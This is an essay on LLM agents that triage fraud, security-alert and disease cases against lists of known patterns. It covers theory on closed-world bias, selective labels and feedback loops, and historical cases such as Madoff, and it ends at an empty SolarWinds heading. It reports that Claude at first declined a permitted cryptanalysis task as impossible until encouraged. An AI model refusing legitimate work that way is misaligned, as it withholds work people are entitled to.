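# AI agents that match cases to known patterns, and the detection of new kinds of threat

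## How agents score cases, and what makes a threat new

Banks, computer-security teams and public-health agencies all search large streams of routine records for a small number of harmful events, mostly by comparing the records with harm they have seen before. Banks use typologies, which are written descriptions of known schemes and their warning signs. Computer-security teams use catalogues of attack techniques, and public-health agencies use case definitions, which state the criteria a patient must meet to count as a case of a given disease. Organisations have begun to use LLM agents for some of this comparison. An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that can call tools (a database search, for example) over several steps to reach a decision.

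Speed is a large part of the appeal of AI agents. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reported that the Omaha bank FNBO credits AI agents with halving the time it takes to research alerts about fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering. But a list of known patterns contains only what somebody has already recorded, and fraudsters, intruders and diseases change. Do agents that work from such lists systematically miss what the lists leave out, and would human investigators do better? The answer depends partly on where in the process the list is used.

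### From an alert to a decision

In an invented case, a twenty-year-old student opens a checking account at a US bank in March. On a Tuesday in May, five people with no visible connection to the student send the account a total of $9,400, and by Wednesday morning $9,000 of it has gone to a cryptocurrency exchange. The bank's monitoring software has a rule that raises an alert when an account less than six months old passes on more than 90 percent of its incoming money within 24 hours, and this account triggers it. The student may be a money mule, someone who lets criminals pass stolen money through a personal account, either for a fee or without understanding what is going on. The five people may also be friends of the student who pooled their savings to buy bitcoin.

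FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the US banking regulators' examination manual for the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), divides the handling of suspicious activity into five steps: identifying unusual activity, managing the alerts, deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report, filing it, and watching activity that continues. Alerts can come from software, from a bank employee who notices something odd, or from police asking about a customer. LLM agents mostly start work after the alert. The review *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* places them in investigation and compliance, where a system often has more time per case than when scoring live payments.

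The first review of a case is called triage. The reviewer either closes the case or escalates it for closer examination. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) defines an investigation agent as one that collects the evidence for a single case, reaches a verdict and explains its reasons in writing. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) describe such an agent for anti-money laundering (AML) cases. It uses five kinds of evidence: the alert itself, including the rule that fired; the surrounding transactions; what the bank knows about the customer; the bank's policies and typologies; and earlier cases with their outcomes. The model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the case, and must cite evidence for each important claim.

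For the student's case, a search of the typology library would probably return the entry on mule accounts, which describes a recently opened account that receives money from several unrelated people and passes most of it on within a day. The match is close, and the agent escalates. If the library had held no such entry, a search that ranks passages by relevance could still have returned something, because some passage always ranks highest, even if it is a poor match. The agent would then have compared the case with the nearest description available.

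Some agents have more freedom than this. AMLAgent, which *AMLBench* (2026) introduces for tracing funds on blockchains, chooses each query based on earlier results and stops when it needs no more queries and can submit a structured answer. Such an agent can in principle follow a strange transfer that matches no known typology. Commercial products rely more openly on lists of known patterns. In May 2026, FIS (2026), a large banking technology supplier, announced an agent built with the AI company Anthropic that collects the evidence when a case opens and evaluates it against "known typologies", with a human investigator making every decision. FIS planned a general release for the second half of the year.

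US law can require a bank to report a transaction that matches no known typology. According to the FFIEC manual, a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it is not the type the customer would normally be expected to make and the bank, after looking into it, knows of no reasonable explanation. The report form has a box marked "Other", which banks should use sparingly, according to the manual. An agent that closes every case that matches no typology applies a narrower test than the law requires.

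### How a list steers an investigation

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, September 2025) shows in more detail how a list can shape a case before anyone reaches a verdict. It describes a set of cooperating agents that draft suspicious activity reports for human investigators to correct. The agents do not close or escalate alerts, but an agent that did could easily use the same design.

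The system turns the raw alert data into structured summaries and masks the personal details. A crime-type layer then scans the records and free text for broad red flags, such as unusual access to an account or atypical payments. Tree-based models, which combine the outputs of many small decision trees fitted to past data, convert those flags into a probability for each typology. A planning agent receives the resulting ranking and decides which of seven specialist agents to start. The specialists look at transaction fraud, the volume and speed of payments, high-risk countries, the text of messages, geographic anomalies, the health of the account and patterns of disputed payments. Another agent writes up what they find.

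The typologies therefore influence which evidence the system examines. If a scheme is missing from the crime-type layer, the tree models can only give low scores to all the known types or a high score to the most similar one, in which case the planning agent starts the specialists suited to that type. If the decisive clue is in the student's messages to a recruiter and the ranking gives the planning agent no reason to start the text specialist, the clue never reaches the draft.

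The design allows some ways around this. The planning agent also uses feedback from the agents already running and input from the investigator, and several of the specialists look for departures from normal behaviour without reference to a named crime. Naik and colleagues list wider coverage of emerging typologies as future work.

Other designs tie the model more closely to a list of known patterns. The classifier in *Toward An Agentic Approach in Anti-Money Laundering Investigation for Typology Classification* must give each window of transactions one of three labels: structuring (splitting sums to stay below a reporting threshold), layering (moving money around to hide its origin) or integration (bringing it back into the legitimate economy). It has no label for anything else. Pirmorad (2025), in *Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection*, instead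 puts the list in the prompt, which contains four harmless examples and one worked example of each of eight laundering patterns, such as "fan-out", where one account pays many others in a short time. The model then has to judge a new case and name the pattern it observes. It may call a case suspicious for any reason, but every suspicious example in its prompt comes from the list.

### The same steps in security and public health

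A security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers for intrusions, works in much the same way. Detection software raises alerts, and a first tier of analysts closes or escalates them. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, so closing an alert about a real attack lets the attack proceed undetected. Many alerts correctly match a suspicious pattern, but the activity is legitimate in that organisation, and an analyst can only find this out by checking the local context.

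The shared list here is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacks on company networks, grouped under 15 tactics, which are the goals an attacker pursues along the way. Analysts map what they see on a machine to these entries. The catalogue keeps changing, so whether an attack is on the list depends on the list's date. The April release split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", according to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), and the October release added techniques that involve AI.

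*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage system in which one agent routes each alert to the most relevant of seven predefined workflows. Each workflow has its own criteria for action. The one for impossible travel escalates when two logins come from places more than 500 miles apart, with too little time between them for the journey. The system marks an alert as actionable if any workflow escalates it. Otherwise, the alert goes into one of four non-actionable categories, including "undetermined", which is for alerts with insufficient evidence. An unfamiliar attack could plausibly end up there, grouped with harmless alerts even though nobody had found it harmless.

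Public health uses case definitions where banking uses typologies. A definition of measles typically starts with fever and a widespread rash, and a suspected case is then confirmed by a laboratory result or a link to a confirmed patient. An agent would check clinical notes and laboratory reports against these criteria. Epidemiologists can write a provisional definition for a new disease only after somebody notices that several patients have something unusual in common. A patient who fits no definition still has a doctor, which is an advantage over banking, where nobody keeps looking at an alert once it is closed.

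### Four ways to detect a threat

An LLM agent is usually one component among several. The four methods in common use differ in what people have to supply beforehand.

Rules and signatures need the most exact knowledge, because somebody has to understand a scheme well enough to write it down. A rule states a condition, like the 24-hour limit in the student's case, and a signature is a specific trace of a known attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file. A small error can make either one miss its target. The FFIEC manual gives the example of a filter that is meant to catch cash structuring but flags only daily cash transactions above $10,000. It misses people who structure their deposits, because they stay just below that figure.

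A supervised detector is a model that learns warning signs from past cases labelled harmful or harmless, so nobody has to specify them. It needs enough labelled examples, but a type of fraud that investigators have never recognised has no cases labelled harmful, and its past cases may well be labelled "harmless" in the training data.

An anomaly detector learns what is normal and flags departures from it, so it needs no examples of harm. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (Sahay, Eapen and colleagues, 2026) trained an autoencoder, a model that compresses each record and then tries to rebuild it, on harmless network traffic. The model rebuilds familiar traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so the size of the error can measure how unusual a record is. The method needs past data that is reasonably free of attacks. People must also choose the right measurements, since a detector that receives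 only amounts and times cannot detect an unusual message. Even with good data, unusualness is a poor guide to harm. An inheritance or the sale of a house looks abnormal in most people's accounts, and a careful criminal's activity may look ordinary.

LLM agents start with much broader information, because their training text covers published accounts of many crimes, intrusions and diseases. They can work without any labelled cases from the organisation that uses them, but they need access to the right records and instructions about what to look for in advance. According to Tsegai and colleagues, the main advantage of agents over earlier automation is that they can decide they need more evidence and go and get it, whereas older systems process evidence by a fixed procedure.

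This flexibility helps only with cases that reach the agent. Sahay and colleagues send the language model only traffic with a high priority score, to save computation and limit invented findings. Pirmorad recommends a similar order for banks, with a lightweight classifier first and the language model for borderline cases. If the earlier stage rates a new kind of attack as routine, the agent never sees it.

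### What counts as new

A new threat is a harmful scheme, attack or disease that is absent from the typologies in use. New threats vary widely in how much they resemble known ones, as the student's account can illustrate.

The smallest change from a known pattern is a variant. In this example, the recruiter tells the student to wait nine days and then send the money on in four parts. Anyone who understands the mule typology will still recognise the scheme, but the rule with the 24-hour limit won't flag it.

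A recombination puts known steps together in an unfamiliar way. The gang buys goods from a large online shop with stolen card numbers, returns them, and has the refunds paid into the student's account. The student then spends the money on gift cards. The bank may well have separate typologies for stolen cards, refund abuse, mules and gift cards, but none for the whole sequence. The most telling sign in the mule typology is also missing, because the money now comes from a respectable retailer instead of five strangers.

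A scheme with no precedent is harder to invent. Suppose the gang pays the student and two thousand others to move only their own clean money, in a particular rhythm, for a year. The bank's anomaly detector, which keeps updating on recent activity, comes to treat that rhythm as normal. The gang then sends stolen money through other accounts in the same rhythm. The student never handles stolen money, so no description of a mule fits. Even if no investigator anywhere has recorded such a scheme, it has a partial precedent in computer security, where researchers have long known that an attacker can corrupt a model by planting chosen examples in its training data.

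How new a threat is depends on whose knowledge it is compared with, as well as how much it differs from familiar schemes. A threat is new to the list if the typologies in use lack it, new to the model if the model's training data lack it, and new to the world if nobody has recorded it. Suppose a fraud bulletin describes the refund scheme in January and the bank adds it to its library in June. The scheme is no longer new to the world by January, but it is new to the list until June. It is also new to the bank's supervised detector, which learned from last year's cases and still has no labelled examples of the scheme in June. A language model whose training text includes the bulletin may recognise the scheme at once, while one whose training ended the previous autumn has to rely on its general knowledge.

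These distinctions affect how to interpret the evidence. If an experimenter deletes a scheme from a typology library, the scheme becomes new to the library, but the language model may still have been trained on detailed descriptions of it.

### Recall, precision and the cost of false alarms

Four quantities describe how well a triage system performs. Recall is the share of real threats that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real threats. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats. The false-alarm budget is the share of harmless cases that reviewers have time to examine. The table shows an invented month at one bank, in which the base rate is 1 percent and the system uses its full false-alarm budget of 5 percent.

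| | All cases | Escalated | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of known types | 95 | 79 | 16 |
| Threats of one new type | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless cases | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 | 9,425 |

The system flags 80 of the 100 real threats, a recall of 80 percent. Its precision is 80 out of 575, or about 14 percent, so reviewers find roughly six harmless cases for every real one. Recall is 83 percent for the known types and 20 percent for the new one, a difference that the overall figure hides. Few managers would have noticed if the system had missed all five new threats, because overall recall would have dropped by only one point, to 79 percent.

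Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Tsegai and colleagues used a sample of 1,247 security alerts, of which 225 (18 percent) were attack-related, although they note that confirmed compromises make up a negligible fraction of the alerts analysts process in practice. A system with the same recall and false-alarm rate as the one in the table would reach a precision of about 78 percent on that sample, and 94 percent on the test set Pirmorad built, which is half laundering and half harmless.

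The bank in the example could calculate its precision from its own files, because reviewers look at all 575 escalated cases. It could not calculate its recall, because it learns whether a case was a threat only if someone investigates it, and nobody reopened the 9,425 cases that include the 20 missed threats.

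## Theory: why a system built on known patterns might miss new ones

A bank that never reopens its closed cases cannot count the new threats it misses, so it has to rely on theory to guess whether there are many. Researchers in network security, computer vision and statistics have given reasons to expect that it misses many. But most of these researchers had much simpler systems in mind than LLM agents, and there is a serious argument that agents avoid much of the problem.

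### The closed-world argument

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made this argument about network security in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Researchers had published a great deal on using machine learning to detect unknown attacks, but few organisations ran such systems. Sommer and Paxson argued that this was because machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples, while people were using it to find things that resemble none of them. A spam filter works well because its developers can collect plenty of both spam and ordinary mail, and new spam looks much like old spam. Nobody can collect examples of an attack that has not happened yet, so developers trained their systems on normal traffic and treated everything else as suspect. This approach relies on a closed-world assumption, that the training examples cover everything normal.

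Typologies describe known kinds of harm, and a bank that relies on them can come to treat a case that matches none of them as harmless. Often nobody decides this explicitly, but it results from the workflow if a reviewer can only escalate a match or close the case.

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem a formal definition for image recognition. In almost all tests up to then, every class of object in the test had also appeared in training, which is closed-set recognition. In open-set recognition the test also contains unknown classes, and the right answer for those is "unknown". A classifier that always returns the most likely class cannot give that answer, so Scheirer and colleagues require that it can also reject an input. They measure how open a problem is with a formula:

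openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the system has to identify. For a classifier that has learned eight laundering patterns and has to identify those eight, openness is 1 − √(16/16), or zero, if the test contains only those patterns. If the test contains 24 patterns, openness is 1 − √(16/32), or 29 percent. The formula only counts classes, so a slightly altered mule scheme that counts as a separate class raises openness as much as a scheme with no precedent.

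A classifier that cannot reject an input may also be very confident in a wrong answer. Scheirer and colleagues describe one trained to tell dogs from frogs and birds. It draws a boundary between the groups and calls everything on one side a dog, however far it is from any dog in the training data. A raccoon falls on that side, so the classifier labels it a dog.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen at a bank. Suppose a simple model separates mule accounts from harmless ones by the number of unconnected people or firms that pay into the account in a week. Once fitted, the model sets the log-odds of a mule (the natural logarithm of the odds) to that number minus four. The student's account, with five senders in May, gets log-odds of 1, which is a 73 percent probability of being a mule. In the refund scheme, the only sender is a large retailer, so the log-odds are −3 and the model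 rates the account 95 percent likely to be harmless. An account that collects donations for flood victims from forty strangers gets a probability of nearly 100 percent of being a mule, even if no account in the training data had more than ten senders. These percentages measure how far a case lies from the boundary, not whether the training data included that kind of case.

Scheirer and colleagues address this by penalising a classifier for applying a label far from its known examples. Their "open space risk" is the share of the region labelled "dog" that lies far from any known dog, and their method adds a second boundary so that the label covers only a limited band. A bank could use the same idea to send the flood appeal to a person instead of labelling it a mule. But a rule that rejects distant cases would miss the refund account, because it looks much like thousands of harmless accounts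 that received a refund that week.

Escalating whatever the model is unsure about doesn't solve this either. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, states that "uncertain is not unknown", because an input from an unknown class need not look uncertain to the system. The survey also argues that the common remedy of adding a catch-all class for everything irrelevant is insufficient for unknown inputs. Network security still has this problem. It is the focus of *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, in which Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues review machine learning for detecting attacks in traffic.

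The closed-world argument applies to an LLM agent to the extent that its designers have given it a closed set of answers. An agent can write that a case fits none of the typologies and is still worrying, unless the developer requires it to output a fixed label, as in the three-label laundering classifier. Even an agent with open answers may miss the refund scheme, simply because the records look innocent.

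### Selective labels

The closed-world argument concerns one system at one moment. Another problem can build up over several years, because the system's decisions determine what its owners learn. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes are not a random sample.

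D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls the problem ubiquitous and describes encountering it while consulting for a company that made small loans. The company wanted to know whether an AI system would make better decisions than its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when the officers had approved a loan that the system would have refused, but there were no such records for loans that the officers had refused and the system would have approved.

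In triage, the missing records are those of closed cases. Suppose a bank tests a new agent on last year's alerts. If the agent closes a case that an analyst escalated, the investigation file shows whether that was a mistake. If the agent escalates a case that an analyst closed, there is no file, and the bank will probably count the escalation as a false alarm. An agent that recognised a scheme that all the analysts had missed would get a worse score for it.

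Suppose a system processes 1,000 cases of a known scheme and 100 cases of a new one in a year. It flags 80 percent of the known scheme's cases and 5 percent of the new scheme's, and investigators confirm every real case they receive.

| | Known scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Flagged and confirmed | 800 | 5 |
| Closed and filed as harmless | 200 | 95 |
| Share with the label "harmful" | 80% | 5% |

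The bank ends the year with 805 confirmed cases, of which 5, or 0.6 percent, belong to the new scheme. The new scheme's true share is 100 out of 1,100 cases, or 9.1 percent. Anyone who judged by the confirmed cases would underestimate that share by a factor of about fifteen.

The closed cases do further damage if the bank uses them as harmless examples when it retrains its supervised detector. The training data would contain 100 examples of the new scheme, 95 of them labelled harmless. A model that fitted these labels perfectly would give a case of the new scheme a 5 percent probability of harm and a case of the known scheme 80 percent. (Truly harmless cases that look similar would lower both figures.) The new model would have learned its predecessor's mistakes, and ten times as much data from the same process would make its estimates more precise without correcting them.

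### How the loop feeds itself

A feedback loop forms when the bank uses the confirmed cases to decide where to look next. If it assigns investigators or sets alert thresholds according to last year's findings, the new scheme gets hardly any attention, and the following year's file may contain fewer than five cases of it.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues worked out mathematically how far such a process can go in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their model, a town has two areas and one police officer. An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

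If a visit to A turns up a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B 11 percent, a sensible system would divide the visits almost equally. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn model instead shifts visits towards B until practically all of them go there. If the two rates are identical, the split settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so the system never detects that the areas are alike.

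Crimes that residents report soften the effect, because those reports come in no matter where the officer is. In the formula Ensign and colleagues derive, if such reports get a tenth of the total weight, A gets about 38 percent of the visits in the example. Its fair share is 48 percent, and without the reports it would end up with none. Banks get similar reports when customers complain about stolen cards. Money laundering rarely has a victim who calls the bank, so I expect the loop to be stronger there.

 

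The urn model simplifies by assuming that the officer finds crime at its true rate in both areas, whereas a bank's system may examine a case and still fail to recognise a new scheme. Labels in banking are also worse than in the model. *AMLgentex* (2025), which introduces a simulator for money-laundering data, points out that a transaction reported to the authorities is not a confirmed case of laundering. Banks rarely hear how their reports turned out, and by the time they do, criminals may have changed their methods.

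Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that even better statistics cannot establish the current fraud risk of automated approvals from a bank's own records without further assumptions. The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, none of the cases that the system is now approving automatically is fraudulent, and in the other, all of them are. The outcomes of these cases have not arrived yet, so the bank's records are the same in both worlds. Any procedure that relies on those records alone must produce the same result in both, and a guarantee that the risk is low would be false in the second. Auditing a random sample of automated cases helps a great deal, but the results describe the past, so the bank still has to assume some limit on how fast the risk changes.

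One such assumption is that experts who all decide the same way are right. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding labels to the data where experts agree and their consistency seems to come from expertise. With a new threat, this could add many wrong labels, for example if every analyst closes refund cases because none of them has heard of the scheme behind them.

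An LLM agent can have the same problem without any retraining, because it can treat old decisions as evidence. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated food delivery company, where the experimenters know which couriers steal orders. In one task, the agent has to deactivate the thieves among 308 couriers whom the company's risk engine had warned in the second half of the year but never deactivated. A longer version of the prompt describes the theft scheme and recommends using the engine's decisions from the first half of the year as a guide to what thieves look like.

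Of the 203 couriers the engine had deactivated, 199 were thieves, but so were 254 of the 456 it had left alone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the engine's decisions as labels to build several statistical models. On later cases from the same history, the models reached an AUC of 0.932, meaning that a courier labelled a thief ranked above one labelled honest about 93 percent of the time. The agent then acted against only one courier, who was not one of the 78 targets.

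With a shorter prompt that left out the scheme, its economics and the pointer to the engine's history, the same model compared delivery evidence with the destination buildings. It caught 40 of the 78 and banned no innocent courier. The shorter prompt raised the average score from 8.8 to 32.0 out of 100 across 47 matched pairs of runs with various models and settings. Tomitsuka and colleagues caution that the prompts differ in three places, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels. Still, one model in the comparison scored extremely well against the historical labels and failed completely at the task.

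### Why flagging the unusual is not enough

Instead of relying on lists of known harm, a bank could flag whatever is unusual, but the number of false alarms makes this difficult. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects about ten records. If a detector catches all 20 of those records but also wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, it raises about 10 false alarms, and 66 percent of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only 2 percent are real. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring the alarms long before the share of real ones fell that low.

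The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

When threats are very rare, the second term in the denominator dominates, so reducing false alarms improves precision far more than raising recall does. In the published tests that Axelsson reviewed, the statistical anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for this network. Some signature detectors came close to the required rate, but they detected far fewer of the previously unknown attacks. Later experiments measured this loss by hiding one type of attack at a time. The tests Axelsson reviewed date from the 1990s, and detectors have improved since, but the same arithmetic still applies.

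If a million bank cases include 100 new threats, an anomaly detector that catches half of the threats at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce 50 hits and 9,999 false alarms. Reviewers would open about 200 cases for every hit. To match the 14 percent precision of the invented bank in the earlier table, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.03 percent, some thirty times lower.

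Sommer and Paxson added that an anomaly detector reports only that something is unusual, and a person then has to work out what it means. Changing the detector's threshold does not remove this difficulty. LLM agents could, because they can review alerts far more cheaply than people can. Suppose an agent examined all 10,049 alerts, kept 40 of the 50 real cases and passed on only 3 percent of the false alarms. Human reviewers would then receive about 340 cases, of which 12 percent would be real. But the agent would have to recognise harm that matches no known typology. If it were instructed to compare each alert with a list of known typologies, it would tend to close the 50 cases that the anomaly detector had been installed to find.

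### Why knowledge of old threats may carry over

Real new threats are usually connected to patterns already in the system, though the arguments so far are mostly based on the assumption that they aren't. Thieves still have to get hold of money, move it and turn it into something they can spend, and there are a limited number of ways to do each.

Stone (2022), a security researcher at Google, found that at least 9 of the 18 previously unknown software flaws that attackers were caught exploiting in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. According to The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities*, over 40 percent of the full year's 41 flaws were variants. Somebody who understood the old flaws thoroughly had a good chance of finding many of the new ones. More than half of the year's flaws were not classed as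 variants, although an intruder who gets in through an original flaw may do familiar things afterwards.

Knowledge of one kind of crime can also help detect another. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) describes an attempt to detect money laundering through insurance claims, where confirmed examples are very scarce. Fraud claims with no recorded suspicion of laundering were about ten times as common, and adding them to the training data improved the detection of laundering. The laundering cases already involved suspected fraud, so the result is better evidence for transfer between similar schemes than between very different ones.

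A scheme made of familiar steps gives an investigator several chances to notice it. The refund scheme has four: stolen cards, refund abuse, a mule account and gift cards. If an agent had an independent 60 percent chance of recognising each step, it would notice at least one of them 97 percent of the time. The student's bank probably has records of only the refunds and the gift cards, which lowers the figure to 84 percent. Noticing a step is much easier than justifying an escalation, because many honest customers return goods and buy gift cards. Still, an agent that investigates why a student with no purchases keeps receiving refunds is close to uncovering the scheme, even without a typology for the whole sequence.

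Language models are well suited to such questions because their training data covers ordinary life as well as crime. They can look for an innocent explanation and detect when there isn't one. The US reporting rule for banks sets the same test. Their training data may also describe a scheme before the bank lists it. The feedback loop looks weaker too, because an investigator or an LLM agent could write a usable typology in an afternoon from five confirmed cases, which are few for a supervised detector.

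### The attack on HAWK

Some AI systems have found things that no person had recorded. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, or method of proving who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after the result appeared.

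The discovery fits the transfer argument well. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack if somebody could find it efficiently, but they had not settled whether anybody could. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. The attack was new, but the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) observes that it "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics" and instead extends well-known tools.

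Anthropic's second project suggests that a model can be limited more by the task it is given than by its ability. The project aimed to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Claude at first declined to try and said improvement was impossible. The researcher replied that models tend to think this and therefore don't try. Claude then rewrote its own working instructions to call for original ideas. After a few more encouraging messages and several days' work, it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. *Argo-Bench* provides similar evidence, because the model that caught no thieves with one prompt caught 40 with another. On this view, an agent misses new threats mainly because its task is to match cases to a list.

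Triage differs from cryptanalysis in ways that weaken the comparison. Mythos Preview had a single target and strong encouragement to find a flaw in it, while a triage agent faces thousands of cases that are nearly all harmless. If investigating each alert cost as much as the HAWK attack, the anomaly detector's 10,049 alerts would cost about a billion dollars. Checking an answer is also much harder in triage. Anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers a key, but a bank has no comparable test for whether a suspicious account is laundering money. Even in cryptography, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result.

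According to Anthropic, two agents were working on the idea that broke HAWK, and one rejected it early as infeasible. The attack survived because the other kept going. In a triage system with one agent per alert, the rejection would have closed the case.

### Where the two views predict different results

Both sides can agree that an agent will miss some new threats if its only options are to match a case to a known pattern or close it. They disagree about how many it misses and what would help.

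Suppose an experimenter deletes only the mule typology from an agent's library. If the library limits what the agent can detect, recall on mule cases should fall far below recall on the remaining schemes. If the model's general knowledge carries over, recall should hardly move, because its training text contains plenty about mules. Schemes that appeared after the model's training ended are a harder test. The closed-world argument implies that recall on these will depend on how closely they resemble a listed pattern on the surface, so recall on the refund scheme should be low. The transfer argument implies that it will depend on whether the steps are familiar, so recall should be fairly high on the refund scheme and low only on schemes without precedent.

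Changing the instruction is another way to separate the two. If the task is the main limit, an agent that may report anything important should find many more new threats than the same agent with a narrow instruction. The comparison has to use the same false-alarm budget for both, because an agent that escalates twice as many cases of every kind will catch more new threats without being any better at recognising them.

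A further test is to give human investigators the same list, the same records and the same few minutes per case as the agent. They should miss many of the same threats if the list and the task limit detection, but do clearly better if the weakness lies in the models.

If nothing interrupts the feedback loop, a new scheme should stay a tiny share of confirmed cases year after year, even while it grows. If transfer works, recall on the scheme should instead jump soon after the first few confirmed cases, once somebody has read them and added a description to the library.

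## Records of how new frauds and intrusions were first noticed

People recorded how a few major frauds and intrusions were first noticed long before anyone could test these predictions by experiment. The records include details that the theory leaves out, such as what the person who noticed was doing at the time and whether a typology already covered the threat.

### The Madoff fraud

Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York broker, confessed in December 2008 to a multi-billion-dollar Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors supposed profits out of later investors' money. Ponzi schemes were decades old and familiar to fraud examiners, so this was a known type of fraud. Madoff hid it behind an investment strategy that few clients understood. He claimed to buy 30 to 35 large American stocks and to trade options on them (an option is the right to buy or sell something at a set price). In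 this strategy, selling some options brings in income but caps gains, and buying others limits losses.

Harry Markopolos managed a product similar to Madoff's at Rampart, a Boston investment firm. Around the start of 2000, two colleagues asked him to copy Madoff's strategy so that Rampart could compete. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), he says he needed five minutes with a one-page marketing document to suspect fraud and less than four hours to be certain.

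Markopolos spent those hours checking whether the strategy could produce the advertised returns. A fund that holds large American stocks should rise and fall partly with the market, and he would have accepted a correlation between 30 and 60 percent, but Madoff's was 6 percent. The fund had lost money in 3 of 87 months, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had fallen in 28 of them.

There were also too few options for Madoff to be trading as he claimed. Markopolos calculated this in *Requested Files* (2001), the notes he e-mailed to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. On one day in May 2000, all the outstanding options of the type Madoff claimed to sell covered about $8 billion of stock. Even if Madoff managed only $3 billion, the low end of the estimates, his fund would have needed more than a third of them, and Markopolos knew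 that no single trader held so many.

Markopolos didn't need a fraud typology for this. He asked how the fund could earn such returns and found that its stated method couldn't produce them. Afterwards he considered two known types of fraud as possible explanations, a Ponzi scheme and front-running, in which a broker trades just ahead of a customer's large order to profit from the price change the order will cause. He estimated that front-running could have earned enough, so he kept both explanations open in 2000 and 2001. He dropped front-running later, when the fund had grown so large that the brokerage's customers would have noticed it.

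The SEC received this analysis several times and still missed the fraud. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) reports that the agency received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. In 2005, Markopolos submitted a version that listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, found that staff had carried out two investigations and three examinations but had never confirmed with an independent party that Madoff's trades existed.

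The SEC's 2004 and 2005 examinations of Bernard Madoff's firm concentrated on front-running. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) explains why the first one did. In 2003 a hedge fund manager had complained, asking among other things whether the market was big enough for the trades Madoff reported. The complaint did not mention front-running. Nobody acted on it for more than six months, until a separate tip alleged front-running. The examiners planned their work around that tip, and some said they had not seen the manager's complaint.

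The examiners nevertheless found signs of the real fraud. They discovered that Madoff's secretive fund business earned much more than his famous brokerage, but none of them was concerned. In the second examination, an assistant director wrote to the institution that supposedly settled Madoff's trades, and it replied that the account had shown no activity in the period. The assistant director decided that the reply needed no follow-up and, according to the examiners, never told them about it.

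Laboratory experiments on attention make it plausible that the narrow instruction was to blame, but the staff also had other handicaps. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reported that an examination team consisted entirely of lawyers, whose experience was mostly in general litigation. The Washington Times (2009) quoted Kotz as telling senators that many people "just didn't believe" Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme. Consultants who later repeated parts of the examinations concluded that independent trading data would probably have exposed the fictitious trades, although they already knew about the fraud. The case shows that people checking for one typology can miss another, even one that is on everybody's list.

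### The SolarWinds intrusion

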